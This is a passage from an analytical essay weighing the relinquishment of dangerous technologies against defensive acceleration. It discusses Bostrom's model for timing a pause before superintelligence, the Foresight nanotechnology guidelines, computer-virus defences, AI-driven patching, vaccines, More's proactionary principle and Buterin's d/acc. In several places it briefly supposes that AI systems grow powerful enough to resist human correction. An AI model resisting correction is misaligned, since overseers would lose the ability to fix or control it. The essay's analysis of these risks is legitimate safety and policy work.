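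In a more elaborate model, safety research speeds up once a superintelligence is ready but not yet in general use, because researchers can test the real system and use its help. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, and the remaining risk is about 26%. Bostrom summarizes the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Where the technology would normally take ten years to arrive, the best course in the model is to skip those years if possible and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

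This advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed. If the worst problems appear only in systems that can resist correction, as Scher and colleagues fear, the final months could be the most dangerous time to study them. Competition might also prevent a developer that had raced to a safe stopping point from stopping there.

Bostrom points out that the best launch date differs between people. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. Better medicine would favour a later one. If, without superintelligence, death rates fell to the level of healthy 20-year-olds, the 1.3-year pause would grow to 6.3 years. People who share More's horror of ageing could therefore reasonably want to speed up research on ageing and slow down AI.

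### Replies to Bostrom

Most of Bostrom's critics object to what the model leaves out. Häggström complains that Bostrom, whose earlier work did so much to draw attention to future generations, has left them to a later paper. A commenter on Bostrom's online version calculated how much this matters. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people who consider only their own lives do best to wait 8 months, and their life expectancy is 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of later generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

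The wait is longer still if survival of the species is all that matters. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of AI against the other dangers that accumulate while people wait. If those other dangers add up to a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and AI risk again starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best chance of survival comes from waiting about 29 years, until the AI risk is just under 1%. This is longer than the earlier 8 months only because people are trying to protect something different. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors should accept even more.

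It is unclear how much most people care about the distant future. Häggström thinks an average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Another reader cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. That reader also mentioned falling birth rates, but people can have few children and still want humanity to continue.

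Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim hope of immortality. Under Bostrom's simple model, the chance of success has to be at least 3%, but a generation that followed the model could still stake all its descendants on a 4% chance. Bostrom answered that he was not endorsing the person-affecting view, and that philosophers often study one part of a complicated moral question at a time. He also thought governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

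Another commenter pointed out that death is the worst possible outcome in the model. If a superintelligence obeyed a few powerful people who kept everyone else in permanent servitude, a life expectancy of 1,400 years would not make up for it. Even a small chance of this outcome, which the model leaves out, could justify a longer wait.

Jan Kulveit, lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, thought the comparison with surgery left out the patient's other wishes, such as for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that patients still make the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can help them. That is true in a hospital, where each patient chooses only for themselves, but nobody could refuse if a company or government launched a superintelligence. Häggström's demand for consent is therefore a serious problem for the comparison.

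Kulveit also predicted that people would use the paper as a general argument for acceleration, despite its disclaimers. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit a later one, exempt the military, or let chips and algorithms keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. He adds that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research. Within days of the paper's release, Clark (2026) gave it a headline in *Import AI 445* that kept little of this caution: "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to decide when to stop.

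## What do opponents of relinquishment propose instead?

Kurzweil and More both wanted precautions in the development of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Kurzweil proposed giving up a few specific designs and publications while continuing research in the fields they came from. Both also wanted much more work on defensive technology, which detects, blocks or repairs harm from other technologies.

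### Giving up one design at a time

Kurzweil's main example of fine-grained relinquishment is older than Joy's essay. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft safety guidelines for nanotechnology. The guidelines came to include the rule Kurzweil cited against building anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. A 2004 version from the institute describes how engineers could obey it. Any self-replicating machine should need something that exists only where people deliberately supply it, such as an exotic energy source. It should also be unable to evolve, so designers would store its instructions in a code that any copying error scrambles completely, which would keep a mutant from working.

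Companies would grade themselves from 0 to 5 on each of eight items, for a maximum of 40. In principle, a company could get zero for building a replicator that survives in nature and still score 35. The scorecard was meant to start a conversation, but a total score is a poor measure of compliance with a rule that is unsafe to break even once.

The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle proposed a further safeguard, the "broadcast architecture". One central computer would hold the complete plan that an ordinary replicator carries within itself, and would send instructions to many tiny machines, for example as pressure waves. Each machine would carry out instructions as they arrive and store none of the design, so copying would stop when the signal stopped. Freitas and Merkle call this "inherently safe" because the machines cannot work alone. They compare it to living cells, in which the nucleus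 sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins.

Kurzweil wrote in 2000 that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology. This is compatible with a ribosome's dependence on the nucleus, because the cell carries its nucleus wherever it goes. The architecture's safety depends entirely on keeping the instructions outside the machines that replicate. Kurzweil conceded in his 2005 lecture that a determined person could defeat the system. One way would be to give each machine enough memory to store its instructions and pass them on. The central computer is another weak point, since anyone who seized it could command every machine.

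Neil Jacobstein, who wrote several versions of the guidelines, accepted that a "sophisticated and determined adversary" could get around most such controls. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) still preferred them to a ban, arguing that even a ban that was 99.99% effective could leave development to the 0.01% who evaded it. The same 0.01% would ignore his guidelines, but everyone else could stay in the field and build defences. His argument therefore depends on how well those defences work.

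Joy himself contributed to the guidelines. At a Foresight workshop in May 2000, a month after his essay appeared, he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Unlike self-grading, insurance would give someone outside the company a financial reason to check its precautions.

Joy and Kurzweil came closest to agreement over the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. In October 2005, after scientists reconstructed the virus, the US government put its full genome in a public database. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called this "extremely foolish", since making a virus, unlike making a bomb, requires no rare materials.

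Kurzweil and Joy would let influenza researchers continue their work but limit what they publish. Scientists could publish particular findings, such as a mutation that may help explain why the virus was so deadly, but share its full genetic sequence only with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances. They also wanted international agreements to limit such publications, and a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses.

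Their proposal came too late for this genome, and they compared un-publishing it to gathering horses back into the barn. The journal *Science* had required the researchers to release the sequence as a condition of publication, so that rule would have had to change before anyone wrote the paper. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's argument a year earlier that defenders control computer viruses because responsible people have wide access to the necessary knowledge, and that restricting it would have slowed them down. Vetted access is a reasonable compromise for influenza, which relatively few laboratories study, but it would be much harder to vet everyone who writes software.

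### Is a ban on superintelligence fine-grained?

Kurzweil never gave a formal test, but in his examples the rest of the field carries on, people can get most of the benefits in another way, and a colleague can tell from a design or manuscript whether it breaks the rule.

A ban on superintelligence alone does fairly well on the first of these, because most of its supporters would let people keep using many kinds of AI. Whether specialised systems could replace the lost benefits is unknown. The ban does worst on recognition. Engineers can leave out a machine's ability to copy itself in the wild, but every improvement in general ability brings AI closer to superintelligence, and developers often learn how capable a model is only after training it. Kurzweil would probably compare the ban to giving up nanotechnology, given his 2024 remark about how hard it is to restrict any fundamental AI ability.

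A rule closer to the Foresight rule would forbid specific abilities. Developers could agree not to build AI that can copy itself onto outside computers or redesign itself without human approval. Casar's "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a rule of this kind if someone defined "recursive self-improvement".

So Kurzweil would have to call the ban broad, judging by his own examples. His main reason for opposing broad bans is that they stop responsible people from building defences, but he has no technical defence against a hostile superintelligence that this ban would block. In the 2005 lecture he argued instead that AI will grow out of human society, so society should embody openness and democracy, though he admitted that this was not foolproof.

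Kurzweil added in 2024 that each step towards superintelligence has to win acceptance in the market, which rewards developers for making AI beneficial. Customers can reject a product that serves them badly today, but not one whose danger appears only when it is powerful enough to resist correction. A friendly superintelligence might defend people against a hostile one, but only if somebody builds the friendly one first and gets it right.

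### The lesson of computer viruses

Kurzweil's best evidence that defence can work is the response to computer viruses. When viruses first appeared, people feared they would become sophisticated enough to destroy the networks they infected. They did become more sophisticated, but programmers learned to respond to each new one within hours or days. He called the result an immune system, and noted that it had developed in an industry with no licences or product certification. By 2005, he said, nobody had taken the internet down "for even a few seconds".

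In 2000 Kurzweil estimated the damage at much less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit of computers and networks, which would make the benefit more than a thousand times as large. In the 2005 lecture he said only "hundreds of times". He gave no calculation for either figure. Such an average also cannot rule out a disaster, because a technology could do a thousand times more good than harm every year for many years and then kill everyone.

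He also argues that because computer viruses rarely kill, many people are willing to write them and society's response is relaxed. Far fewer people would release something lethal, he says, and society would fight it much harder. This is plausible for vandals and thieves, but it gives little reassurance about the person Joy feared, who wants people to die.

Two computer worms show what the immune system can and cannot do. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by SQL Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. The worm reached most of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes, so a response within hours came far too late. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many administrators had not installed it. Slammer disrupted cash machines and an emergency call centre near Seattle, but it destroyed no data, and restarting a computer removed it. In 2017 the WannaCry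 worm disrupted British hospitals two months after Microsoft had released the relevant fix. In both cases, people's ability to repair the machines afterwards mattered at least as much as how quickly programmers responded.

### AI and the rush to patch

AI now finds software flaws much faster than people can. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown flaws, could in principle help defenders more than attackers, because a company can search its own code before releasing it and permanently remove flaws.

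After AI finds a flaw, somebody still has to write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine. Publishing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. If AI finds 1,000 flaws in an organisation's systems and staff can safely install 20 patches a day, the last flaw stays open for 50 days, however quickly the AI found it. Installing patches faster closes flaws sooner but leaves less time for testing.

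Organisations are racing to patch flaws that AI has found, and patching can itself cause failures. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, as the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The director of national intelligence blamed patching for the agency's outage. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said its own did not stem from AI.

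That is one of several outages, so it would be wrong to treat the whole week as a consequence of AI. It fits an older pattern. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, which took days.

Kurzweil could fairly say that the defenders in these cases acted quickly and the systems recovered. Joy could say that a defence had disabled what it was protecting. The software record so far supports both of them, and it supports Kurzweil more strongly only because computers are so easy to restore.

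### Why bodies are harder to patch

Kurzweil wanted the same speed in medicine, and in 2005 he proposed a rapid-response system based on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Scientists would read a new virus's genome within days, design a drug to block its genes and quickly increase production of it. He thought that existing technology was good enough to do this, but that nobody was organising the work. He also complained that, unlike bioterrorists, scientists developing defences have to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration.

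The Covid-19 pandemic tested a similar plan, with messenger RNA vaccines instead of RNA interference. Scientists published the genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain began vaccinating the public in December, when the recorded death toll worldwide had passed 1.5 million. The world did not reach a billion doses until April 2021.

Kurzweil is right that testing took up much of the delay, and regulators might shorten it in an emergency. But they have more reason for caution than software companies usually do, because serious harm from a vaccine can't be undone the way a bad update can, by reinstalling the old version. A vaccine that seriously harms one person in 10,000 would harm 100,000 people if a billion received it. Even a vaccine approved instantly would still have to be given to each person individually.

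How much a delay matters depends on how fast the threat grows. If a replicator doubles every d days without obstruction, then during a response that takes T days it multiplies by

2^(T/d)

If cases of a disease double every three days, a response that takes 30 days allows them to increase about a thousandfold, and one that takes 60 days allows about a millionfold increase. Growth slows as people avoid one another or become immune, but halving the response time can still save far more than half the victims.

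Ecosystems are even harder to protect. Nobody can vaccinate every wild plant and animal against mirror bacteria, for example, or bring back a species after its last member has died. The virus analogy is therefore good evidence that defenders can keep up when they can distribute a repair over a network and start again after a failure, but it provides little evidence about threats where they can do neither.

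### Shields that attack what they protect

In his essay for *Wired* (2000), Joy objected that defensive shields would come too late and would themselves be dangerous. His main target was Drexler's proposal for an active shield of nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy argued that nothing could stop the shield from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere. He also quoted the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that a total defence against missiles might be possible in a century or so, but that the technology would also produce weapons far worse than missiles.

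Kurzweil replied that people have autoimmune diseases too, but nobody would choose to live without an immune system. Jacobstein made the same comparison but conceded that sophisticated attackers could turn a nanotechnological immune system against itself. However, the human immune system became reliable through evolution, as enormous numbers of animals with worse ones died. There is only one biosphere, so engineers could not improve a shield by letting earlier versions fail.

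In Kurzweil's own worst case, hostile nanomachines might first spread in secret until they held one in every thousand trillion of the biosphere's carbon atoms, then all start copying themselves at once. He estimated that they would consume the rest in about 90 minutes. That requires about 50 doublings of roughly 108 seconds each, so with 18 minutes left, the machines would still hold less than 0.1% of the carbon. Freitas's limit on heat would stretch the 90 minutes to weeks or months unless the machines were far more efficient than any known design. Without that limit, no one could design a defence after the attack had begun.

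The defenders would therefore have to be in place already, spread throughout the living world. Kurzweil pointed out in the lecture that such a shield would look just like the first stage of the attack. Freitas proposed a safer version, in which factories that cannot copy themselves make defenders as needed. Kurzweil thought this would work for a while, but that defenders would eventually have to replicate to keep up with more advanced threats. He would exempt them from the Foresight rule, his first example of fine-grained relinquishment, which would then permit the most widespread replicators anyone has proposed.

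Joy's worry that a defence could itself be dangerous therefore applies strongly to a self-replicating shield, but only weakly to most ordinary defences. A vaccine may harm some of the people who receive it, but it cannot destroy a forest, as a runaway replicator might. His worry about timing applies to defences more generally. Kurzweil agreed that defence is a race but never showed that the defenders would win.

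### Whether to speed up everything

Writing for the Extropy Institute, More argued that open societies should win the race by developing the technologies faster and putting more effort into defences. He welcomed voluntary limits such as the broadcast architecture but admitted that less cautious or less benevolent developers would refuse them, which he saw as another reason to accelerate. He left genetic engineering out of his reply because he thought its danger insignificant beside those of nanotechnology and AI. That judgement now looks mistaken, since dangerous biology has arrived well before dangerous nanomachines.

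More later turned this attitude into a rule for making decisions in *The Proactionary Principle*, which drew on a 2004 online summit where Kurzweil and Freitas were keynote participants. He was responding to the precautionary principle, which in its stronger forms requires people who want to introduce a technology to prove that it is safe. More would put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. He would also have decision-makers count the benefits that a restriction would prevent, treat natural and technological risks alike, and deal with known threats before hypothetical ones. A revised version (2005) added a trigger for reviewing each decision when conditions may have changed.

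Several of these rules would improve any debate about relinquishment. A review date, for instance, would stop a temporary moratorium from becoming permanent through neglect. But More also recommends learning by acting, which works only when people survive their mistakes. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, describe the choice as fixing problems along the way or resolving them before acting. Fixing problems along the way is usually fine for a new kind of solar panel, but the first serious problem with a self-replicating machine might leave no one alive to fix it.

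The principle's rules can also conflict. One ranks known threats above hypothetical ones, so malaria, which kills roughly 600,000 people a year, comes before an engineered plague. But More also tells decision-makers to prefer the measure with the highest expected value and to give priority to irreversible harm. A 1% chance of a plague that kills everyone amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, which would put the plague first. He doesn't say how to weigh these rules against each other, so a supporter and an opponent of a ban could both claim to be following him.

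Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, proposed a more selective policy. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, at least in a world of many independent powers with limited surveillance. But he thought people could still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and in what order. This idea is the origin of differential technological development, which he still recommended in 2019.

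An example shows how this differs from general acceleration. Suppose a weapon needs ten years of research, and the defence against it needs ten years of research plus two years to manufacture and distribute. The world is then exposed for two years. If all research goes twice as fast, the weapon arrives after five years and the defence after seven, so the world is still exposed for two years, but sooner. If extra money instead cuts only the defensive research to eight years, the defence is ready at the same time as the weapon.

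Max More would object that nobody can sort technologies so neatly. AI that finds software flaws partly supports his objection, because both attackers and defenders can use it. But the choice is often clearer when a technology is put to a specific use. A government can pay to patch hospital computers without paying for tools to break into them. Laws and public opinion can also reduce a technology's commercial potential, and Bostrom's policy allows bans as one way to slow dangerous technologies.

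The most prominent recent version comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Fortune (2023) reported that his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* responded to a similarly titled manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thought AI was fundamentally different and needed unique care. He called his alternative "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also mean decentralised, democratic or differential.

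In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin explained why he adds decentralisation to defence. He argued that free societies do best when people can easily defend themselves. He expects a period of general conflict, followed by rule by the strongest, when defence is hard. A government could respond to the danger by concentrating power, so he wants defences that work without concentrated power. That would rule out Merkle's central computer but allow better air filtration and more secure software.

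Buterin's optimism rests partly on the claim that when one generation of technology causes a problem, the next one fixes it. His examples are smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. All three developed slowly enough for people to notice and respond. The world also dealt with the ozone damage partly by phasing out the chemicals that caused it, which is fine-grained relinquishment with substitutes available.

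If legal liability for AI's harms proved too weak, Buterin would consider a way to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would keep running only if international bodies approved them every week, and each approval would cover all the chips at once, so no government could exempt its own. This applies Merkle's idea to AI, because the chips would stop if the approvals stopped. It also requires the kind of central control that Buterin otherwise wants to avoid, though he would divide it among several bodies.

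| | What to speed up | What to slow or give up |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Defences, starting with those against viruses | Specific designs and publications |
| More | Advanced technology in open societies, especially defences | Inherently dangerous methods, voluntarily, where safer ones exist |
| Bostrom | Protective technologies | Dangerous technologies |
| Buterin | Defences that do not concentrate power | Large-scale AI computing, briefly, if milder measures fail |

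### Surveillance without a ban

Defence can also require people to give up privacy. Kurzweil wanted police to use computer-assisted surveillance, and he expected governments to need occasional access to the software that would one day run inside people's bodies and brains. He recognised that governments could abuse this power, and hoped to find a middle way between safety and privacy. Yet he rejected broad relinquishment partly because enforcing it would require a totalitarian system.

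Inspectors who enforce a ban look for forbidden work. Without a ban, police have to find the few people who intend harm among the many who do similar work legally, and they may have to read private messages to do it. Suppose that a million people have the skills to make a dangerous pathogen and ten of them plan to use it. A screening system that catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly picks out 1% of everyone else would flag about ten plotters and 10,000 innocent people.

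Kurzweil could answer that a broad ban would need at least as much surveillance and would also deprive people of new medicines. This reply is strong for biology but much weaker for AI while training the most capable models still takes huge data centres. Inspecting data centres would intrude far less on private life than monitoring the software in people's brains, although the draft treaty's interviews with researchers would intrude more than the inspections.

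Some defences avoid the problem because they don't require finding a culprit. Kurzweil wanted a worldwide programme of random, confidential blood tests to detect new pathogens early. Air filters remove a virus no matter who released it. Governments could pay for a great deal of this kind of protection against engineered plagues without deciding whether Joy was right about relinquishment, but nobody has yet invented an equivalent for a hostile superintelligence.
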